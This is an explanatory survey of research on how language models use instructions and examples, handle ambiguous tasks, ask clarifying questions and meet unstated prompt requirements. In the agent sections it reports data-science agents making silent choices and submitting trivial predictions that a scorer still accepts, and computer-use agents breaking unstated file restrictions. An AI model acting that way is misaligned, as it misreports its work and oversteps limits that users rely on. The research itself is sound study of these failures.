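This is linear regression, like predicting a house's price from five features without knowing how much each one matters. The inputs and the noise have a variance of 1. In the main illustrations, $d$ is 5, and each hidden number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10 before any evidence.

The instruction supplies a guess for each hidden number. If the instruction is relevant, each guess is typically off by about $\tau$, and the researchers measure specificity as $c=1/\tau^2$. Errors of about 1 give $c=1$, and errors of about 0.1 give $c=100$.

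An instruction's *effective sample size* is the number of extra examples that would reduce the error as much as the instruction does. If a prompt with an instruction and 10 examples is as accurate as a prompt with 25 examples and no instruction, the instruction's effective sample size is 15.

### The value of a reliable instruction

If the instruction is certainly relevant and the prompt has no examples, the best prediction uses the guesses unchanged. Each of the $d$ guesses adds $\tau^2 = 1/c$ to the expected squared error, so the total is $d/c$.

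Now suppose there are $t$ examples and no instruction. If every example gave equal information about all the hidden numbers, the error would be $d/t$. But the inputs are random, so some combinations of the hidden numbers get less evidence than others. The error is therefore larger. If almost nothing is known about the hidden numbers beforehand, it is $d/(t-d-1)$, as long as $t$ is greater than $d+1$. The instruction is worth the $t$ that makes the two errors equal:

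$$\frac{d}{c}=\frac{d}{t-d-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=c+d+1$$

With $d=5$ and $c=100$, the instruction is worth about 106 examples, and the error is 0.05 either way. The formula is less accurate for vaguer instructions. With $c=1$, it gives 7 examples, compared with 5.9 in the researchers' setting.

Adding examples makes such an instruction slightly less valuable. After 100 examples it is worth 103 more, and in the long run its value approaches 99.9 examples. An instruction that covers only part of the task becomes more valuable as examples are added. If it gives precise guesses for three of the five hidden numbers, it is worth only 3.2 examples at first, because the other two cause nearly all the error. After 100 examples have filled in those two, it is worth 44.

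### The cost of a 10% chance of error

Suppose the same instruction, with $c=100$, has a 10% chance of concerning the wrong task. Without examples, nothing shows whether it does. The best policy is to multiply each guess by 0.9, which leaves this expected squared error for each hidden number:

$$\tau_0^2-p^2(\tau_0^2-\tau^2)=10-0.81\times(10-0.01)\approx 1.91$$

Here $\tau_0^2$ is the starting variance of 10. For five hidden numbers, the error is about 9.5, roughly 190 times the error with a reliable instruction. A few examples can match an error this large. Each example gives one noisy equation about the hidden numbers, so four examples leave one combination of them unknown, with an error of about 10. The instruction is worth about 4.7 examples, compared with about 106 for a reliable one.

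Making the unreliable instruction more specific barely helps. Raising $c$ from 1 to 100 increases its value only from 4.1 to 4.7, but multiplies the value of a reliable instruction by about 18. The rare cases in which the unreliable instruction is wrong cause nearly all of its error, and more detail can't reduce that error.

The unreliable instruction and a reliable but very vague one with $c\approx 0.52$ are both worth 4.7 examples at the start. Examples can tell them apart because they show whether the instruction fits. After 100 examples, the unreliable instruction is worth 83.5 more examples, while the vague one is worth only 0.45. The unreliable instruction's value dips to 4.6 at three examples before reaching 18.5 at eight.

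The figure of 83.5 can overstate how useful the instruction is. By the formula above, 100 examples alone reduce the error to about 0.053, and another 83.5 would reduce it to about 0.028. The instruction saves many examples at that stage, but it can remove little error because little is left.

### Whether models use instructions this well

Nguyen and colleagues first trained small transformers on these regression problems, and the networks came close to the ideal. With $c=10$ and reliable instructions, an instruction helped the networks as much as 14.3 examples, compared with an ideal of 16.1. But the weight they gave an instruction depended on how reliable instructions had been in training. Networks trained with 90% reliable instructions still scaled the guesses by about 0.88 when every test instruction was relevant, and got only 60% of the possible benefit.

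The researchers then gave six language models a simpler problem. The prompt lists a few numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 and asks for the next one. The instruction states where the curve's mean is likely to be, for instance around 510 with a standard deviation of 30. Specificity is now the variance of the numbers divided by the variance in the instruction, so here $c$ is $60^2/30^2=4$. With $n$ numbers that average $\bar{y}$ and a stated mean of $m$, the ideal prediction is:

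$$\frac{c\,m+n\,\bar{y}}{c+n}$$

If the numbers are 548 and 431, their average is 489.5 and the ideal prediction is about 503. If the instruction gives a standard deviation of 10, $c$ is 36 and the ideal prediction rises to about 509.

The researchers ran 200 problems with the models' reasoning turned on and off. The table gives the median effective sample size for prompts with one, two and four numbers.

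| Model | $c=4$, no reasoning | $c=4$, reasoning | $c=36$, no reasoning | $c=36$, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 3.5 | 3.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | undefined |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | undefined |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 3.3 | not tested | 28 |

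Without reasoning, no model got even a third of the value of the more specific instruction, but with reasoning, most came close to the ideal. The value is undefined for two models because their error with the instruction was lower than any they reached from numbers alone. Qwen3.5 9B's predictions were nearly ideal, but gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

A more specific instruction also contains a more accurate mean, so a model might benefit without using the stated standard deviation. To check, the researchers kept the accurate means but stated the larger standard deviation. The ideal value fell from 34.6 to 13.7, and the values for the three models that had matched it fell to between 11 and 14, which shows that these models were using the stated standard deviation.

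In the next test, the instruction was wrong in 10% of cases. The prompt gave this probability and said that when the instruction was wrong, the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. The ideal value was 5.0, and almost all of it came from using the listed numbers to judge whether the instruction was right. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 reached 5.0, GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8, and Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol reached only about 1.

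This ability depended on how much the prompt specified. In another version, the prompt gave a 50% chance that the instruction was wrong and described the mean in that case only as "unknown". GPT-6 Sol mostly kept its trust in the instruction at 50%, regardless of the numbers. When the prompt specified the alternative, the model adjusted its trust almost exactly as the ideal predictor did. Informal wording also caused trouble. When the prompt described the mean as about some value, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 often just repeated the first value, even after reasoning.

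Nguyen and colleagues also tested written instructions. The model had to sort messages into two folders under one of 60 possible rules, and a note narrowed the rules to two. To an ideal predictor that had already seen two sorted messages, the note was worth 11.4 more examples. With reasoning, it was worth 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol. Without reasoning, it was worth 13.5 to GPT-6 Sol, more than to the ideal predictor, even though the model's error was nearly five times as high. The model learned so slowly from examples that even a poorly used note replaced many of them.

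These results suggest another possible reason why GPT-3 did equally well with good and bad instructions. Its 16 examples might already have conveyed what a good instruction would have added, and outweighed a bad one. That can't explain T0++'s results, because it had no examples. The results also suggest giving examples alongside any instruction that might be wrong, so that the model can check the instruction against them.

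The exact figures don't carry over to everyday prompts. The formulas come from synthetic regressions, and the language-model tests use small artificial problems, most of which give specificity and reliability as numbers. People rarely state how likely their instructions are to be wrong, so a model has to infer that from the wording, as well as how much the instructions leave open. The theory also treats an instruction as either relevant or irrelevant, while a real one can be right about the format of a report and wrong about its audience.

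## When a prompt fits more than one task

A prompt has *task ambiguity* when two or more different tasks fit everything in it. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a clear task that has an ambiguous input. For example, if the task is to say whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear, but the phone could belong to either person. More instructions or examples can remove task ambiguity, but they wouldn't settle whose phone it is. The distinction blurs when the whole prompt is one question, because the question is both the instruction and the input.

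Task ambiguity has at least four common sources:

- A phrase can have several senses. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give the question "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could ask for a translation or for the flower that is the cultural symbol.
- The prompt can leave the scope open. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", from the same paper, could call for a continent, a front or a single battle.
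- The prompt can omit the criteria for success. In an example from Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, the task is to find cacti in aerial photographs, and the prompt mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure". The user might want a probability for each photograph or a plain yes or no.
- Two features can always occur together in the examples. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, label positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic.

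Writing tasks often leave several details open. Niwa and Iso (2024), in *AmbigNLG*, studied 2,500 of them and found that about 75% lacked at least one useful detail, most often keywords to include, background or a theme. They counted a detail as missing only if adding it brought GPT-4's output significantly closer to a reference answer. But they also used the reference answers to write the details, so some may have helped by revealing part of the answer.

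### Two features in every sentence

Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a test in which every sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so if its label is X, X could stand for either the animal or the location. The other two pairs of features are the type of leader (religious or secular) with the pronoun ("he" or "she"), and the type of noun (proper or common) with the form of the verb (negated or affirmative).

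The first experiment compared informative and uninformative instructions. Each prompt had two labelled examples, such as "The hawk is in the canyon" with X and "The director is in the museum" with Y. The examples differed in both subject and location, so either could explain the labels. A query such as "The hiker is in the meadow" has a human subject, like the museum sentence, but an outdoor location, like the canyon sentence. An informative instruction named the feature that mattered, while an uninformative one had the words "category withheld" in its place. Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.

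With the name withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected when nothing favours either feature. The exception was negation, where people scored 100%, perhaps because it stands out to them. With the informative instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six features, and two of OpenAI's large post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did much worse, including the base GPT-3 with 175 billion weights and OpenAI's smaller post-trained models, so neither size nor post-training was enough by itself.

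The second experiment withheld the name throughout and increased the number of examples from 0 to 20. The two features now varied independently. Each of 96 people labelled 20 sentences, seeing the right answer after each one, and each model received 720 such sequences. The researchers compared them with a Bayesian learner that guesses until the examples reveal the task and makes no mistakes afterwards.

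The first example can't reveal the task, because either feature could explain its label. Each later example has a 50% chance of differing from the first in exactly one feature, and its label then shows which feature matters. The probability that the task is still ambiguous after $n$ examples, for $n$ of at least 1, is therefore:

$$P(\text{ambiguous after } n \text{ examples})=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

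This is 50% after two examples and about 6% after five, so the Bayesian learner should label the next sentence correctly 75% and 97% of the time. (A perfect learner would do slightly better, because both features often imply the same label for the next sentence.)

The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, who did about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model. That model also beat the 175-billion-parameter base model. Every model fell well short of the Bayesian learner, which had the advantage of knowing which two features to consider, while the people and models had to work that out. People may also have got tired or distracted.

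Tamkin and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-002's post-training had included ambiguous examples. They fine-tuned the large base model on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four of the features, then tested it on the other two. It did as well as text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control version, fine-tuned on prompts in which only one feature varied, didn't improve. This is good evidence that training on ambiguous prompts helped, though the new tasks had the same structure as the training tasks, with two features and the labels X and Y.

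A small test with a more practical task shows how easily this kind of ambiguity can go unnoticed. In the test, text-davinci-002 had to write commands to create storage on Amazon's cloud service. Both examples in the prompt happened to have Japanese customers and a data centre in Japan, so for a new customer the model could either keep the Japanese region or choose one to match the customer's name. It switched regions far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. When the prompt included a third example, with a name of the same origin as the new customer's, the model almost always kept the Japanese region.

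### The feature a model prefers

Si and colleagues studied which feature a model uses to label text when the examples in its prompt fit two features equally well. One feature always came from the dataset's usual task, such as sentiment, and the other was something else, such as topic, length or final punctuation. They prompted the base GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 with 16 examples that fit both features, then tested both models on 1,200 texts for which the two features implied different labels.

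Both models had a strong tendency to classify text by sentiment rather than by the alternatives. On questions about a passage and on natural language inference, the base model tended to use shallow features, such as whether two texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to perform the usual task. Neither showed a clear tendency when the usual task was to detect toxic comments.

The researchers then tried to make the models use the alternative feature. The table shows how often the answers followed that feature, averaged over all datasets.

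| Change to the prompt | Base GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation before each label | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced with ones that fit only this feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is the most surprising. Text-davinci-002 followed the alternative only about half the time, even though eight examples contradicted the usual task. A Bayesian learner choosing between these two features would need an extreme prior to remain so undecided. The effect of suitable label words also varied widely. They raised the rate at which text-davinci-002 followed the alternative from 28.7% to 95.5% when the alternative was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, but lowered it from 27.3% to 22.8% when the alternative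 was sentence length.

Examples that separate the candidate tasks also help newer models. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, models with 30 and 235 billion weights were more accurate with such examples than with ambiguous ones. The gap generally widened when the number of examples rose from two to eight, as the log-odds formula would predict.

### Agents that choose without saying so

An *agent*, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, can spend hours on the wrong task before anyone sees the result. Stoisser and colleagues tested this with data-science agents that had to build a predictive model from a table. In one task, the original prompt asked the agent to predict "count", the number of bicycles hired. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible decoy column called "val_2" and asked the agent to "predict value".

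Across 51 such tasks, five models chose the wrong column in 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of runs. The researchers had designed the columns to look equally plausible, so even a highly capable agent that had to choose would be wrong about half the time. The agents' real failure was that their final answers flagged the choice in at most 4% of runs, even when their working notes acknowledged the ambiguity.

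In another 61 tasks, the researchers removed the measure of success from the prompt. In 16% to 62% of runs, the agent either optimised for a different measure or submitted something trivial, such as the same prediction for every case. A scoring program would still accept these files, so a user who checked only that the program ran would have found nothing wrong.

### Why agreement is a poor warning sign

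*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that when a model receives the same request repeatedly, it often writes programs that give the same results, even if the request fits several different programs. Some tools generate several programs, run them on the same inputs and ask the user a question only if the results differ, so they often fail to ask when a request is ambiguous.

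One request in their study is for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's tests accept only the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis altered the descriptions of 378 short Python tasks to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They then used Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B to generate ten programs for each description. For 50% to 73% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the alteration, all ten programs gave the same results on the tests. In 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, the ten programs matched and all failed, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks.

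Disagreement did increase on average, to about 2.8 times its original level for Sonnet 4.5. This fits the theory in *Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a model's uncertainty falls as the prompt gives more information about the task. Disagreement is therefore useful evidence that something is unclear. But a model can be confident about a request that leaves a lot open, so agreement isn't good evidence that the request is clear.

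Repeated answers to a prompt show how likely the model is to follow each reading, which can differ greatly from how likely the user is to mean it. If the model follows one reading 95% of the time, the probability that ten independent answers all follow it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the alternative readings have a total probability of 1%, a tool would need about 300 answers per task to have a 95% chance of seeing any of them. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the intended reading might not be among the alternatives.

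They also simulated a tool that asks the user questions when programs behave differently. A language model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous descriptions, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. Some of its questions also failed to address the main error. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the tool will ask about empty lists, even if both get the main request wrong.

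Models can agree on wrong programs for reasons other than ambiguity. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, 18% to 32% of the original tasks produced ten matching failures, and removing details from the descriptions barely changed that share. Those failures probably occurred because the problems are hard. The altered Python descriptions are also artificial, and some leave so much open that no programmer could be sure of the intended task.

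Newer models still often get ambiguous coding requests wrong the first time. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on requests with six kinds of ambiguity, including missing context and unstated constraints. With access to earlier sessions with the same user, the model had a success rate of 24% to 38% on the first turn and 81% to 88% by the end of the conversation.

### When models ask

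Models rarely respond to an ambiguous question with a clarifying question, even when they can identify the ambiguity. Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models identified ambiguous questions correctly, often 60% to 80% of the time, when prompted to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when the prompt simply contained the question, even the models that produced clarifying questions most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

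Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to express uncertainty because post-training rewards direct answers. But the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it may be smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments reflect a general tendency to answer "ambiguous".

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people, too, seldom ask for clarification when the wording is ambiguous, often because the ambiguity seems deliberate, meant to keep the conversation short. Their questions were mostly about the task, and they often acted first and then asked whether they had done the right thing. Language models that reason before answering asked more questions than those that don't.

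Prompting a model to ask more questions can make it miss fewer necessary ones but ask more needless ones. Stoisser and colleagues let their agents ask one question before starting and tried two policies, one that encouraged questions and one that discouraged them. Under the discouraging policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question on 94% of the tasks where the target column was unclear and on none of the clear tasks. But under the same policy, when the measure of success was missing, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on only 5% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 on none.

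The policy that encouraged questions led models to ask more on ambiguous tasks, but also to ask many on clear ones. When the target was clear, 88% of Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. No model judged well when to ask on both sets of tasks under either policy.

Other tests have also found models asking for too much or too little clarification. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of such trials. *AmbiK* (2025) found that models planning for a household robot typically either never asked for help or always did.

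With a truthful answer to one question, GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong column fell from 63% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 39% to 4%. Real users may not know the answer or may give a vague one, so these figures are optimistic.

Whether an agent asks also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, along with GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks. Each model was paired with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. No one answered the agents' questions, so some runs failed because the agent was sensibly waiting for a reply.

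Huang and colleagues then estimated how often agents would have succeeded if they had received full information whenever they asked a question. Success with a missing goal would have risen to 36.6%, overtaking the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. Asking would have helped much less when the prompt left out a restriction, such as which files the agent could open. An agent can notice that it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about a rule that no one has mentioned. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with a missing restriction but broke the restriction each time, so their success rate was zero. Answers to their questions would have raised it only to 3.2%.

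How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. On average across the incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

### Asking or guessing

A question takes up the user's time, and a wrong guess wastes work. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess about the task is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $q$ the cost of a question. If the reply would settle the matter, asking is better when:

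$$(1-p)\,L>q$$

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user one minute to answer. If a wrong guess takes two minutes to fix, as it might with the tone of a short email, asking saves time on average only when the model's guess is less than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong guess wastes two hours of analysis, asking saves time even when the guess is 99% likely to be right. There is no need to ask when both tasks would give the same answer.

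The best policy for a set of requests also depends on how many are ambiguous. Suppose 20 out of 100 requests are ambiguous and the model guesses wrong on half of those. If the model always asks, the user spends 100 minutes answering, at one minute per question. If it never asks, the user spends 40 minutes fixing mistakes if each takes four minutes to fix, but 600 minutes if each takes an hour. Asking only about the ambiguous requests would take 20 minutes of the user's time, so it matters a lot whether models can tell which requests are ambiguous.

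*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks in which a model could question a simulated user before starting, and found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. Irrelevant replies take up space in the prompt and can cancel out the benefit of useful ones. The paper's own model, trained to prefer relevant questions that the user could answer, matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. *When and What to Ask* (2026) also reports that training improved both the questions and the final answers.

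The rule for asking works only if the model's estimate of $p$ is accurate. A model that writes the same wrong program ten times behaves as if $p$ were close to 1, so it doesn't ask. When mistakes would have serious consequences, the user can instead tell the model to list the plausible readings of the request before it starts. Su and Cardie's results suggest that this will reveal more ambiguity than waiting for the model to raise it, but will also produce some false alarms.

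When mistakes are easy to undo, the model can follow the most likely reading of the prompt and state its assumption at the top of the answer. In the data-science tasks, a line such as "I predicted val_2" would have let the user catch the mistake before relying on the results. An agent should ask permission before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting files, because stating the assumption afterward would come too late.

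## Requirements that developers leave out of prompts

A prompt is *underspecified* when it leaves out something its author needs from the answer. This differs from task ambiguity because the task itself may be clear. For example, a travel assistant's prompt can clearly ask for trip recommendations but not mention visas. Someone chatting with a model can read the answer, see what is missing and ask again. A developer who builds a prompt into a product can't do this, because the same prompt has to work for thousands of inputs that the developer never sees.

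### How often models meet unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models do what a developer wants without being told. They tested models on explaining code to a learner, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they sampled 200 inputs and kept half for testing.

The candidate requirements came from published prompts, a language model's list of likely failures, and mistakes in smaller models' answers. Three people then picked the ones they thought important, leaving 20 for each of the three tasks. Of these 60 requirements, 40% were *conditional*, meaning they mattered only for some inputs. One example is warning travellers about weather that could disrupt their plans.

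Each prompt had a one-line task description and ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared in half the prompts. Python scripts checked some of the requirements, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the rest by following a written plan for each. A person reviewed 1,095 of the model's judgments and agreed with 95.6% of them.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the reasoning model o3-mini. Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which they met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, model and prompt, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

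The models were best at guessing requirements about format, reaching the 98% mark in 70.7% of those cases, though this figure is uncertain because only five of the 60 requirements concerned format. Post-training probably teaches formatting habits because they suit almost any task. For conditional requirements, the share was 22.9%, and even this overstates their success because the judge counted a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. A model that never gave weather warnings would still score 80% if a fifth of the trips needed one.

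Each task had one published prompt. The models met 65.2% of the requirements in these prompts without being told to, and only 14.3% of the requirements were conditional.

All three models are now old, and current ones would probably guess more of the unstated requirements, but they still miss some. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol on 77 everyday digital tasks, marking each component of the work separately. The models lost marks on 16.5 of every 100 components because the work met the explicit request but missed an implicit need. A group of cheaper models lost marks on 22.3 for the same reason. In one task, the user's plan would fail unless the law allowed short-term letting of a whole home, so the user needed to know whether it did. Most of the better models' deductions, for any reason, were small.

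A strong model can also fail because the prompt doesn't specify what the answer must contain. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra decide whether to act on a request, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. It made the right decision 92.57% of the time, but only 50.79% of its responses passed the checks on their content. In all 720 cases where it correctly proposed relaxing a constraint, it left a required field empty or missing, largely because the prompt hadn't consistently specified that field.

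More surprisingly, spelling out what the answer had to contain also improved decisions about whether to act. The researchers used pairs of similar tasks, one that called for action and one that didn't. The share of pairs with both decisions right rose from 76.67% to 98.33% when they specified the required content.

### What happens when the model changes

Models meet a requirement less consistently when the prompt doesn't state it. When Yang and colleagues left a requirement out, the rate at which a model met it varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as when they stated it. They also compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between versions, the rate at which models met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, about twice the share for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

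The 5.9% rate is for a single requirement, so the risk is higher for a prompt that omits several. If a prompt leaves out ten requirements and they fail independently, the chance that an update badly damages at least one is $1-0.941^{10}$, or about 46%. The developer may not notice, since the prompt hasn't changed and no one was testing for that requirement.

A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor at meeting unstated requirements. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave agents simple requests on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, two people want to share a pair of earbuds, so the agent should also switch on mono audio so that each hears the full sound. GPT-5 met every unstated requirement in 44.9% of 205 scenarios, while its successor GPT-5.1 did so in 20.5%. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, reached 48.3%.

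The scores are low partly because the researchers discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed. They also kept only scenarios that at least one of those models passed, which could favour GPT-5 because it was one of the models used for the selection. But GPT-5.2 was too, and it scored only 33.7%.

### How many outputs a developer has to read

Developers usually find a missing requirement by reading outputs until one looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculated how long this takes. Let $q$ be the probability that a given output reveals the problem. For that to happen, the requirement has to apply to the input, the model has to violate it, and the developer has to notice:

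$$q=p_{\text{relevant}}\times p_{\text{violated}}\times p_{\text{noticed}}$$

The probability of reading $N$ outputs without finding the problem is $(1-q)^N$. To find it with probability $p$, the developer needs this to be no more than $1-p$, which gives:

$$N=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer always notices the violation. Then $q$ is $0.2\times0.5\times1=0.1$. For a 95% chance of finding the problem, $N$ is $\log 0.05/\log 0.9\approx 28.4$, so the developer has to read 29 outputs. A developer who reads five has only a 41% chance. The table shows $N$ for other values.

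| Requirement applies | Model violates it | Developer notices | Outputs to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 29 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 59 |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 598 |

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. The developer also has to read a new set of outputs whenever the prompt or model changes. Choosing unusual inputs is more efficient than reading more outputs from ordinary ones, because it moves a requirement towards the top row of the table, where five outputs are enough.

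Noticing that a prompt lacks a requirement is often the hardest part of fixing it, because the output can still look finished. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested, for example, completed their tasks but broke restrictions that the prompt had left out.

### What stating requirements achieves

Writing down the missing requirements helps if they are specific. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. One group prompted the model however they liked. A second first filled in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third used a longer template that also covered edge cases, forbidden behaviour, conditions that must always hold, and rules for choosing between valid results.

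The short template reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%, while the long one reduced them by 47.2%. Without the long template, people overestimated their programs' correctness by about 23 points. With it, people produced better programs and judged them more cautiously. The comparison somewhat favours the long template, because the researchers designed the hidden tests around the same kinds of requirement it covered. The study also used only two tasks and an old model.

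Stating every requirement in a prompt can lead models to miss more of them. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%. Compliance fell by more than 5% for 37.5% of the requirements but hardly changed for others.

### How adherence falls as instructions multiply

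*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known test of this effect. A model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 given words, each counting as one instruction. With 500 words, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them, and models tended to favour instructions near the start of the list.

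*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises the three forms this decline took. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a critical number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined exponentially.

Newer models score far higher. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 report from a company that sells testing software, reran IFScale. Three of the original models did about as badly as before, but the newest ones included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to leave words out at about 750 and missed nearly half when given 2,000.

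But including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow, and an average of 99% still leaves 50 of 5,000 words missing. Developers often need an answer that meets *every* requirement. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with short essays. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

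| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Part of this drop comes from compounding. If failures are independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in under 2% of essays.

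Sonnet 5 also followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, so multiplication explains only part of the decline. With ten rules, it followed all of them in 93.8% of essays, which corresponds to about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 77% of essays, but it did so in only 23.8%, even though the added rules were simpler than the original five.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models. Each added rule reduced the average success rate per rule to about 92% of its previous level, and failures on different rules were nearly independent. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed all the rules together less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference, while letting it correct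 its answer or taking the best of five attempts increased the number of rules it could follow by only one or two.

GPT-5.5 can thus include thousands of required words but often fails to follow seven rules at once. Vasileva counted only perfect answers, and many of the rules required tracking the whole text, such as using an exact number of words. Performance on such rules fell much faster than on rules about including or avoiding a word. There is no single number of instructions that a model can follow, and a limit measured on keywords is a poor guide to how a model will handle a prompt full of conditions and counts.

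### When requirements conflict

Some requirements conflict, so no model can meet them all. Yang and colleagues' product descriptions had to be easy to skim, but other requirements ruled out Markdown formatting and discouraged special characters, which removes most ways of making bullet points. A conflict can also arise from many requirements combined. The rate at which GPT-4o used analogies and examples to explain code fell by 81.3% as requirements accumulated. The researchers saw no obvious conflict and attributed the drop to the model's limited ability. But the same list capped the explanation at 500 words while asking for a step-by-step account, edge cases, side effects and possible applications, which may have left too little space for analogies and examples.

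The risk of conflict grows faster than the list because every new requirement can clash with any earlier one. Four requirements form 6 pairs, and 12 form 66. Vasileva's software discarded impossible combinations before the test, rejecting about 32% of sets of four rules and 98% of sets of 12. A 6% chance of conflict in each pair would produce roughly these figures. Her rules were unusually strict, so ordinary requirements should conflict less often, but few developers check theirs for conflicts.

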